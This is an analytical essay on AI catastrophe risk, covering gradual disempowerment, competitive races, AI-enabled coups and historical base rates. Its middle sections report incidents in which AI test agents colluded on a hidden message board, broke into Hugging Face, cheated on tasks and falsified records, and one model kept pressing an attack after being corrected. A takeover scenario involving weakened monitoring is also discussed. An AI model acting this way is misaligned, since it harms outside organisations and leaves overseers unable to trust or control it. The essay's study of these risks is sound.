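Many past famines happened under governments that didn't answer to the people who were starving. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, argues that AI could leave everyone under governments that don't answer to them, even if no AI system plots against humans.

They describe two ways in which people keep institutions on their side. People do it deliberately when they vote or boycott a company, and they also do it because institutions can't function without them. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies serve consumers because consumers have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI did the same work more cheaply, companies would have less reason to pay people and, in time, less reason to sell to them.

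Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. A government that wanted educated workers and a loyal army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue can often ignore their citizens more easily, and taxes on AI companies could have the same effect.

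AI could also replace police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. A government with automated weapons and surveillance would depend much less on the many people that past mass killings required.

Each step towards this might look sensible. Companies that insist on human oversight could lose business to those that don't, and states that insist on it could fall behind their rivals. Attempts to fix one problem can also make another worse. For example, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could then buy food, but the government would no longer need them, and they would rely on it for their income.

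In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but have little influence. In the worse one, AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy. On Sen's theory of famine, people could then starve in a rich economy. Suppose machines cut the wage of the farm labourer in the earlier example from 1 rupee a day to 0.2, and competition for land doubles the price of rice to 1 rupee per kilogram. For 30 days' work he could buy:

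food = (30 × 0.2) / 1 = 6 kilograms

His family needs 40, so they would starve unless someone supported them.

History supports only part of this argument. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. States also support pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work. Being needed doesn't reliably protect people, since Stalin depended on Ukrainian peasants for grain and still let millions of them starve. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have often done terrible things, but argue that institutions that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If failing to meet those needs no longer led to collapse, a bad system could last indefinitely.

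The argument also depends on what people do while they are losing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI will advance without interruption. If people noticed in time, they might slow it down. Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who tries will face pressure from companies, states and public opinion at once, but no society has yet tested that prediction.

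### Slowing down together

In a security dilemma or a tragedy of the commons, everyone might prefer restraint, but nobody wants to be the first to hold back. AI developers say they are in this position. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

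The leaders of the four biggest developers soon endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours on 12 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month six American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on safety. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. The signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (Reuters, 2026). These deadlines concern monitoring and do not address the speed of development.

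International agreement has been harder to reach. In November six countries and ten companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits the companies to some independent testing and to shutting down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced.

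Anthropic did slow down alone. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

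So competition doesn't make restraint impossible, but outsiders can't easily tell how much restraint there was. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) points out that only Anthropic knew the original date, and only Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The company kept releasing products, and its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one in a filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

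Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. It wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. According to El Balad's *OpenAI and Anthropic call for controls on the development of superintelligent AI models* (2026), Amodei thinks only a law can make everyone comply. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for shared standards so that cautious companies wouldn't lose out. These appeals fit the structural account well, because both companies want rules that also bind their rivals. But the companies would also make the same appeals if they wanted credit for caution without slowing down much.

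A law in one country might not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants a pause as soon as possible, then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If Chinese leaders feel the same way about the United States, both countries will keep developing AI for fear that the other will build it first.

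### Past successes

Rivals have cooperated before. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them now, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out almost all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

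These cases are evidence against the claim that competition always prevents restraint. Many countries could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to, although some of them felt safe because the United States had promised to defend them. The Montreal Protocol was easier to accept because companies could sell substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals it restricted. AI is harder to give up than nuclear weapons or those chemicals because it brings in money as well as military power.

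Checking compliance may be the larger problem. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Governments can find large AI data centres by their size and electricity use, but it's much harder to tell from outside what a company is training there. Rivals have little reason to slow down if they can't verify that others have done so.

### AI as normal technology

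Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay on extinction with Lazar, offers a different reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to take decades, because people have to turn new methods into useful products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working.

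*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) notes that hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's "thinking" models nearly a year after their release. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite its obvious drawbacks. On this evidence, the competitive pressure Dafoe describes leads people to adopt new technology much more slowly than the Production Web scenario suggests.

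Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. This gives companies, regulators and users many chances to limit what a system can do. They think people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and they say such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

There is good evidence of slow adoption in hospitals, factories and governments. The evidence is weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model to build the next one without waiting for anyone else to adapt. Anthropic's 14-day rule is about this use. A system can also do harm before its release. Some of the AI agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 did so during their developers' own tests.

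Gradual disempowerment could also happen if adoption is slow. If AI replaced workers and officials over 50 years, people would have more time to respond, but institutions could still end up not needing them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know what comes after the period they describe. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects that effects may be gradual only at first. Its author also argues that the West mustn't slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks, and this sort of reasoning keeps a race going.

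### How a race can release a rogue system

As Krueger warned, a structural catastrophe can still involve a rogue AI. As an invented example, suppose five companies are developing powerful AI. A company that rushes has a 2% chance each year of losing control of a dangerous system, and a careful one has a 0.5% chance. If all five rush, the chance that at least one system escapes is:

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% a year

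If one company becomes careful and the others don't, the chance falls only to 8.2%. If all five become careful, it falls to 2.5%.

If every company kept rushing, at least one escape within seven years would be more likely than not, so catching one dangerous mistake might only delay a disaster.

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. This is compatible with a structural account, because competition affects how willing developers are to hold a model back.

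Critch tells a story called "Flash War" that combines an accident with a structural cause. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. A system malfunctions and reports a false attack, and the war that follows kills everyone. More reliable sensors would make such a war less likely, and so would ending the threats.

In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in another people retaliate on public instructions. Critch treats the two as the same process. Petrov's decision in 1983 not to pass on a false alarm suggests they may differ in an important way, because a person can disobey an instruction that a machine would carry out.

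## Where would a superhuman agent break the pattern?

Mass killers have relied on officials and soldiers who could ignore their instructions, as Petrov could. The killers also learned slowly, had only one body, grew old and risked discovery. They faced these limits because they were human, and a superhuman agent might escape some of them. No AI system has yet clearly outperformed humans at planning, persuasion, research and coordination together, so any comparison involves some guesswork.

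### Human limits

An AI system could run as many copies of itself as its computers allowed, and these copies could do work that a dictator needs planners, spies and clerks to do. Unless it also controlled robots, the system would still need people for physical work, such as carrying rifles or repairing power lines, but it could pay or deceive them. They might not know what they were helping with, just as many ordinary members of Aum Shinrikyo didn't.

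A person takes decades to become an expert and then has to teach the next person almost from the beginning, whereas every copy of a trained AI model starts with what the model learned. But nobody has written down all the practical knowledge that a difficult project needs, and many experiments take as long for a machine as for a person. The F-35 fighter jet took about 15 years from design to large-scale production, and cleverer engineers would have saved only part of that time.

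An AI system can run in several data centres at once, so shutting down one copy may not stop it the way a bullet stops a person. But the most capable models need a lot of specialised hardware, which limits where they could run undetected. Models don't age, but developers often replace them within a year or two and can retrain any that behave badly. An AI system with long-term aims might therefore have more reason to act quickly than a young dictator.

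Of the limits on human plotters, the risk of discovery may be the one that applies most fully to AI systems. Developers can record everything a model writes, including much of its reasoning, while the police can't read a plotter's thoughts. But these records help only if they are accurate and someone reads them, and large developers run far more AI systems than their staff could watch.

### When is a group of copies one agent?

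A conspiracy becomes riskier with every person who joins it. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 helpers and each has a 1% chance of warning the authorities, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody warns them is:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000

If the helpers are 1,000 copies of one AI model that always make the same choice, the chance is 99%. For real copies, the chance would fall in between, because each copy has its own instructions and information. It depends more on how much the copies' decisions differ than on how many copies there are.

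Copies that share a goal would also need less pay and supervision than employees. But copies with different tasks might compete for the same computers, much as departments compete for a budget. And if the copies are all alike, a developer who finds a dangerous flaw in one has found it in all of them.

Depending on the definition, 1,000 copies of an AI system could count as one agent or as an organisation. If they count as one agent, a lone agent could have the workforce of an army. If they count as an organisation, premise 2 could remain true even after they had killed millions, but it would no longer be reassuring, because it reassures us only when the helpers are humans who can refuse.

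### Rulers who no longer need human help

The same change could benefit a human ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways in which this could happen:

1. A head of state or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
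2. The head of an AI company builds secret loyalties into its systems. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
3. A few people get exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or breaking into computers, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

The first of these would remove a protection that has worked before, which is that soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Machines that obeyed only the plotters would presumably have attacked.

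A coup of this kind would have an agential cause, and the AI would be doing what its owner wanted. It would also need preparation that others could notice and prevent. An army would have to hand most of its fighting to machines before their loyalty could decide a coup. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They want developers to test their AI for secret loyalties and forbid its use in coups. They also want several parties to have access to the most capable AI, so that no one group has an advantage.

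One commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* thinks a human coup would make an AI takeover easier. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and would have few people left to keep those systems in check. If the systems had other aims, they could keep the power for themselves. A planned human coup could plausibly turn into a rogue-AI catastrophe this way, although this assumes the systems would hide their aims from the plotters.

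### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) through a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to private databases.

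These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises but kept the right to redact any non-public information from their report. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

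The agents were trying to pass their test. Roughly 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to complete in the required way, and many agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

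By organising, the agents made up for some of their individual limits. Each had a budget that eventually ran out, but the agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer went on to send hundreds of assignments. Other agents persuaded those with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but would give the group useful information.

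About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but they did not behave like a single mind. Some duplicated each other's work, quarrelled or impersonated one another, and the group eventually invented a way to sign messages to prove who had sent them. At least one agent concluded that the attack was malicious and refused to take part. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined in, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Refusing did little good when so many others were willing, as was also true for the German policemen at Józefów.

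They also tried to mislead their overseer. In the records that Wijk and colleagues studied, at least 20% of the agents considered tampering with the records, and about 7% of the records contained false entries. The false entries found were all small tests, and the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. The agents apparently made no effort to hide their reasoning.

The records made it possible to reconstruct the attack, but there were still far too many for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors that they missed for some time. Copies of the same model had joined the attack, so the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

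The attack faded on 12 July when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down, apparently without anyone intending to stop the attack. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Although the agents had many copies, they were not hard to stop while most of them depended on one company's computers.

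### Other incidents

The attack led other developers to check their own records. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists many of the cases that followed, including these:

| Made public | Developer | What its AI did |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic | Broke into three organisations during security tests |
| 5 August | Meta | Broke into a company during a security test |
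| 18 September | Google | Broke into three companies in May during a security test |
| 24 September | OpenAI | Entered an Australian website of health statistics in June |
| 9 October | Anthropic | Sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police |
| 23 October | Anthropic | Invented identities to press a person into approving harmful software |

Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed on 30 July by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Its models had been told they were in a fictional exercise and had to find a secret piece of information on another machine.

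According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%) by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. If the runs were independent, the true rate for such tests could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Anthropic's figure works out at one break-in per 47,000 runs, but break-ins are a much narrower category than unauthorised actions, and the tests were different. Neither figure is a general rate at which AI systems misbehave.

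The totals have the same problem. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that leading AI companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* says that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations, but these included both victims of break-ins and any organisation whose website its agents might have affected. California's attorney general counts 80 known incidents.

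Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November. Many AI-assisted attacks have human attackers behind them. Such attacks are misuse, and they provide little evidence about whether AI systems would attack anyone on their own initiative.

### Rogue agents or careless companies?

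On one reading, these incidents show that AI systems will act against their developers' wishes. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they understood that they shouldn't. The case made public on 23 October involved Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that the UK institute was testing. Anthropic admitted it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". The model continued even after the company told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real software developers.

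On the other reading, the companies set up the tests badly. Rob Bonta, the California attorney general, is suing OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. OpenAI had some warning, because heavy activity by its agents caused an outage on 4 July. The company paused several tests while it investigated, then allowed experiments to restart three days later. The restart fits Bonta's claim that OpenAI was in a hurry, but his allegations are not court findings, and a company under less commercial pressure might have made the same mistake.

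OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. If so, the problem is less likely to come from OpenAI's own culture and more likely to come from pressures on the whole industry.

The evidence for rogue behaviour is strongest in OpenAI's case, because its agents worked around restrictions. Anthropic, Google and Meta blamed tests that had mistakenly left their models connected to the internet. A model that has been told its target is fictional may not realise it is attacking a real company. Several of these cases are also connected. The same contractor, Irregular, ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models broke into companies, and it said that Meta's incident involved a fault Anthropic had already disclosed. Similar reports from several companies might therefore reflect one faulty test more than a shared tendency in their models.

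Anthropic also seems to have been able to take some precautions earlier. In response to its later findings, it dropped some tests, moved others offline and restricted how its models use the web, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

The counterfactual test supports both readings of the Hugging Face attack. The attack would not have happened with proper isolation, or if the agents had given up when they found their task was impossible. Replacing any one agent, even the founder of the main message board, would probably have changed little, since another agent had started a different board about five hours earlier. Among the agents, the cause looks structural, because other copies in the same position behaved in much the same way. But they behaved that way because of how OpenAI had trained the model, which people could have changed.

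### Is this close to a takeover?

These incidents show that AI systems can cooperate in large numbers without permission and keep going after recognizing that people would object. None was an attempt at mass killing, and none shows that an AI system has the power to kill millions. The agents were trying to complete tasks, sometimes by cheating, and the damage was to computers and data.

Cotra (2026) takes a more alarming view in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She compares the attack with cheating by AI systems six months earlier, when a typical case was a single agent editing a test to make it pass. By that measure, she thinks the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months, agents will be able to run secretly inside an AI company for a long time. They might then recruit newer and more capable models,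 weaken the company's monitoring and take control of its research as people delegated more work to them. Once governments and armies depended on those models, the agents could seize power by force.

Cotra's 50% describes how far the agents' behaviour has moved towards larger groups, longer plans and more deception, not how much of the necessary power they have. The forecast also extends a trend from roughly one jump. There is evidence for something like the first stage of her scenario, but very little for the last, in which agents inside a company defeat armies. One reader doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, since communicating and hiding information can be useful to a system that is trying very hard to finish a task. That distinction would matter less if the task were dangerous.

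### The case against a takeover

AI systems depend on people for electricity, spare parts and new chips. A modern chip factory costs billions of dollars and relies on suppliers in many countries. An AI system that killed most people now would soon lose the machines it ran on. This is a strong reason to doubt that a sudden attack will happen in the near future. It applies less to a system that waited until robots could do the work, or one that kept people alive but controlled what they did.

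A system that relied on people it had hired or tricked would also be vulnerable. Authorities could freeze its money, and the people it had tricked might change their minds. Dictators have usually had true believers as well as paid followers. It isn't clear that an AI system could inspire such loyalty, though cult leaders and online fraudsters have won the devotion of people who rarely or never met them.

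Rival AI systems might help to defend people. If several developers had systems of similar ability and one attacked, the others could detect it and repair the damage. This protection depends on the other systems taking people's side, however. The two models in the Hugging Face attack found a common interest and cooperated readily despite having different tasks, although both belonged to OpenAI. Rivalry can also help attackers, as it did when Tlaxcala allied with the Spaniards against the Aztecs.

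Killing everyone would be far harder than killing millions. People live on every continent and on remote islands, and some can feed themselves without trade. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people. Even the Black Death, on the highest estimates, killed less than half the world's population.

But a superhuman agent, if it had the power and the motive, would probably depart furthest from the historical pattern by killing the people who survived its first attack. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, and a war usually ends when one side surrenders, so both tend to leave survivors. An agent that wanted everyone dead could search for the survivors and switch methods when one failed. It could also kill them without searching if its industry made the planet uninhabitable, much as people have driven many animals extinct by destroying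 their habitat.

### Disruption and permanent loss

A takeover argument therefore has to explain both why a disaster would begin and why people couldn't recover from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that writers often treat as one. The first is human extinction. The second is an irreversible collapse, after which people may survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. In the third, humanity permanently loses any real influence over its future, perhaps while remaining healthy and prosperous.

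For outcomes that begin with a catastrophe, they set out a typical sequence:

1. A dangerous process involving AI begins.
2. It has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. The damage reaches the scale of a whole civilisation.
6. Efforts to preserve or rebuild what matters also fail.
7. The loss becomes permanent.

The Hugging Face attack reached the second stage and spread through part of one company's systems before it ended. A financial crash, a regional war or even a global disaster could go several stages further without killing everyone. Each step needs its own evidence, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate how likely any of them is.

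To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of the six transitions had a 70% chance once the previous one had happened, a process that had begun would end in permanent loss about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). At 90% each, that would rise to about 53%. The later transitions might be very unlikely after an ordinary accident. They would be much more likely with a superhuman agent that had already defeated every attempt to stop it, because it could probably also prevent a recovery. There may also be several routes to permanent loss, and blocking one would not block them all.

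Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them:

gap = AI capability − capacity for control

They admit that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap. A growing gap also doesn't prove that disaster is near, because the existing controls may still be good enough. The idea is more useful when applied to a particular system. For instance, a developer could ask whether its staff would notice an unauthorised message board and how quickly they could shut it down.

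People could permanently lose control through gradual disempowerment, without an initial catastrophe. Delegating decisions to AI wouldn't be enough on its own, because people who can still replace or overrule a system haven't permanently lost control. If they did lose it, they might all survive, and the loss would never appear in a count of mass deaths.

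## How far should the record move an estimate of AI risk?

No past case closely resembles a takeover by AI, but at least two people have used historical base rates as a starting point for estimating the risk. Their estimates are some years old, and nobody seems to have published newer ones using the same method.

### Two estimates from history

Steinhardt estimated a 5% chance of an event killing at least a tenth of humanity within 25 years, then added 10 percentage points for AI, which triples the risk. The 5% comes from history, but the 10 points are his own judgement about a technology that can adapt quickly, copy itself and coordinate. He considered that AI might also prevent disasters, for example by helping research on famine and climate change, but thought that many technologies have such benefits and almost none share AI's dangerous properties.

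So history accounts for only a third of his total. If he used the lower figure of 2.5% from a direct count, it would account for a fifth.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) compares several reference classes to find a prior, which is a probability to start from before considering the details of a case. Its priors for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The table gives its results for a period of 50 years.

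| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable newcomer | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that looked threatening | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | Almost 0% | 59% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

Some of these classes are much better guides than others. The 59% is the share of car models that had a recall, which is far less severe than an extinction. The estimates for AI systems come from fitting curves to a few deaths, and Freitas-Groff warns that none of the curves fits.

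The overall average also depends on the type of average used. The ordinary average across the classes is about 4%, but the geometric mean, which gives very small numbers more influence, is about 0.03%. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while their geometric mean is 0.1%. If one class is the right guide and nobody knows which, the ordinary average is the better summary.

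Freitas-Groff also estimated that AGI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to humans. Most of the figures behind this estimate are shares, such as the half of the world's land that people use, rather than probabilities of a hostile takeover. AI could also control resources on people's behalf. Humans took thousands of years to spread over so much land, so for the comparison with other species he had to guess how fast AI would expand. He gave equal weight to two possibilities: AI would be as slow as a biological species, or its computing power would let it do as much within 50 years as humans have done so far.

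### What harmless inventions can show

No invention has yet caused human extinction. Dividing zero extinctions by the number of inventions would give a risk of 0%, which is too confident, since three harmless inventions would give the same answer as three hundred. Freitas-Groff used a formula that avoids this:

estimated risk = 0.5 / (n + 1)

Here *n* is the number of inventions that could have seemed likely to cause extinction but didn't. The formula starts the count at half a disaster and half a harmless case. After 81 harmless inventions, the count is half a disaster in 82 cases, or about 0.6%.

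The result depends on how one counts inventions and on the starting assumption. When he grouped similar inventions together, the estimated risk rose to 5%, which corresponds to nine harmless categories. Starting with one whole disaster and one whole harmless case would give 1 / (n + 2), or 1.2% after 81 inventions, twice his ungrouped estimate.

The record is better at ruling out high risks. If each invention had carried a 5.5% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving 81 of them. But this limits only the risk from a typical invention on the list, and a run of harmless inventions can't show whether AI is typical.

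### Why the absence of lone killers shows so little

The same formula seems to support premise 2, that no lone agent appears among the causes of the largest death tolls. None of the 17 events on the strict list was the work of a lone agent, so the formula gives 0.5 / 18, or 2.8%. That figure may not be the chance that a lone agent will cause the next catastrophe.

But that would treat the 17 events as 17 occasions when a lone agent could have killed millions and didn't. If no lone agent had the means, there were no such occasions, so *n* is zero and the formula gives the 50% it started with.

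Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives the same result for any starting point:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the record if capable lone agents are dangerous / chance of the record if they are harmless)

If no capable lone agent has ever existed, there was a 100% chance that the record would contain no mass killing by one, whether or not such agents are dangerous. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds that they are dangerous don't change. Someone who thought the chance was 10%, or 90%, should think the same after reading the record.

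This calculation is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published it for AI, but the principle is familiar. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) illustrates it with a fishing net, an example that the philosopher John Leslie discussed at length. Fish 2 cm long slip through the holes, so failing to catch any is no evidence that the water contains none.

The record would matter a great deal if capable lone agents had existed. Suppose there had been ten, each with a 50% chance of killing millions if such agents are dangerous and a 1% chance if they are mostly harmless. The chance that none of them killed millions would be about 0.1% if such agents are dangerous (0.5¹⁰) and 90% if they are mostly harmless (0.99¹⁰). Someone who began with a 50% estimate that such agents are dangerous should then lower it to about 0.1%.

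History contains partial evidence, such as the rarity of pilots who crash planes on purpose. That rarity reflects human motives, so it carries over to an AI system only if training gives the system similar motives. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 are more direct evidence about AI, although they didn't have the means to kill millions.

The record also apparently shows that no capable lone agent has yet appeared by chance. This isn't reassuring, because people are trying to build one.

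### How the structural share changes

Whether most AI risk is structural depends on three quantities:

structural share = s / (s + q × d)

Here *s* is the chance that competition and failing institutions cause a catastrophe without a superhuman agent, *q* is the chance that such an agent appears, and *d* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it appears. The table uses an invented value of 10% for *s*.

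| Chance that the agent appears | Share if d = 2% | Share if d = 20% | Share if d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 98% | 83% | 67% |
| 50% | 91% | 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 85% | 36% | 18% |

Research on past wars and famines can help estimate *s*, but it can't supply *d* and is a poor guide to *q*. Someone who accepts every historical premise could therefore put the structural share of the risk at 98% or at 18%. With *s* at 10% and a 50% chance that the agent appears, most of the risk is structural only if the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe once it appears is below 20%.

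The formula treats the two kinds of catastrophe as separate, which is too simple. If a race between companies leads one of them to release a rogue system, the result appears in the table under the agent. Counting it as structural would raise the structural share without making people any safer. A fierce race could also raise *s*, *q* and *d* together.

### The reference-class problem

The same extinctions can give very different base rates depending on the reference class, as Freitas-Groff shows with large animals. About half of the species died out after humans arrived, which suggests a 50% risk for a species that meets a more intelligent one. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The average is therefore 6.25% per species of great ape, or 0.11% across about 450 species of primate. Which rate applies to AI depends on whether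 AI is more like humans or an average primate.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject all three figures because they think people should treat AI as a tool, not as something like a separate species. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, neither of which has killed a large share of humanity.

It is also debatable whether to measure the rate of catastrophes by calendar time or by economic growth. Steinhardt points out that the world economy has doubled about as many times since 1900 as it did in the nineteen centuries before. If catastrophes kept pace with economic growth, there should be far more of them per decade now. He doesn't see this in his data, but he would like someone to study it properly.

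Critics call the resulting debates "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps answering the other with a new class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows what a person must believe to reach a given number. In his comparison, only the extinction of large animals suggests a chance of human extinction well above 20%, so anyone who claims to get such a high figure from history has to rely heavily on that case. He wants people to use base rates to start a discussion and expects them to adjust the numbers afterwards.

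This is a good argument for looking at several classes, but it doesn't make the result precise. Researchers can disagree enormously even when they use the same model. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the risk that research on influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread outside, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

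The choice of reference class matters even in arguments that use no past disasters. The doomsday argument treats each person as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. On that assumption, there is a 95% chance that the people born so far make up more than the first 5% of the total, which would mean that fewer than 19 times as many are still to come. As *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) points out, a broader class, such as all mammals, gives a more optimistic forecast for that class, because more members have already been born.

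Beard and colleagues found versions of the doomsday argument that give a risk of extinction of less than 2.5% over 5,100 years, and others that give 20% within a century. They rate such arguments very low for rigour, but add that priors matter more when evidence is scarce, so even a weak method could be useful if it improved the priors.

### Histories that nobody can observe

Nobody can look back on a history in which humanity died out, so survivors' records may make the world look safer than it is. If a disaster struck half of 1,000 inhabited planets and killed everyone on 90% of the planets it struck, 500 planets would have escaped it and 50 would have survivors. Only 50 of the 550 surviving civilisations, or 9%, would have the disaster in their records, although it struck 50% of the planets. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) also uses a toy model to argue that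 survivors tend to underestimate catastrophic risks.

Survivors may underestimate how often a disaster happens, but they could correct for this if they knew how deadly it was. If it killed everyone wherever it struck, however, no survivor would have any record of it, no matter how common it was. Similarly, anyone who counts harmless inventions must live in a history where no invention has caused extinction.

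Freitas-Groff thinks survivorship bias matters less for dangers people have created, such as nuclear weapons, because they are too recent for it to have had much effect. That is reasonable if the yearly risk has been low. If the risk had been 5% a year since 1945, humanity would have had less than a 2% chance of surviving the next 80 years, and the effect would be large.

One could also argue that survival is evidence of safety. If half of all worlds were safe and only a tenth of the others survived, 91% of surviving worlds would be safe. Philosophers disagree about whether people can reason this way when they could not have observed their own extinction.

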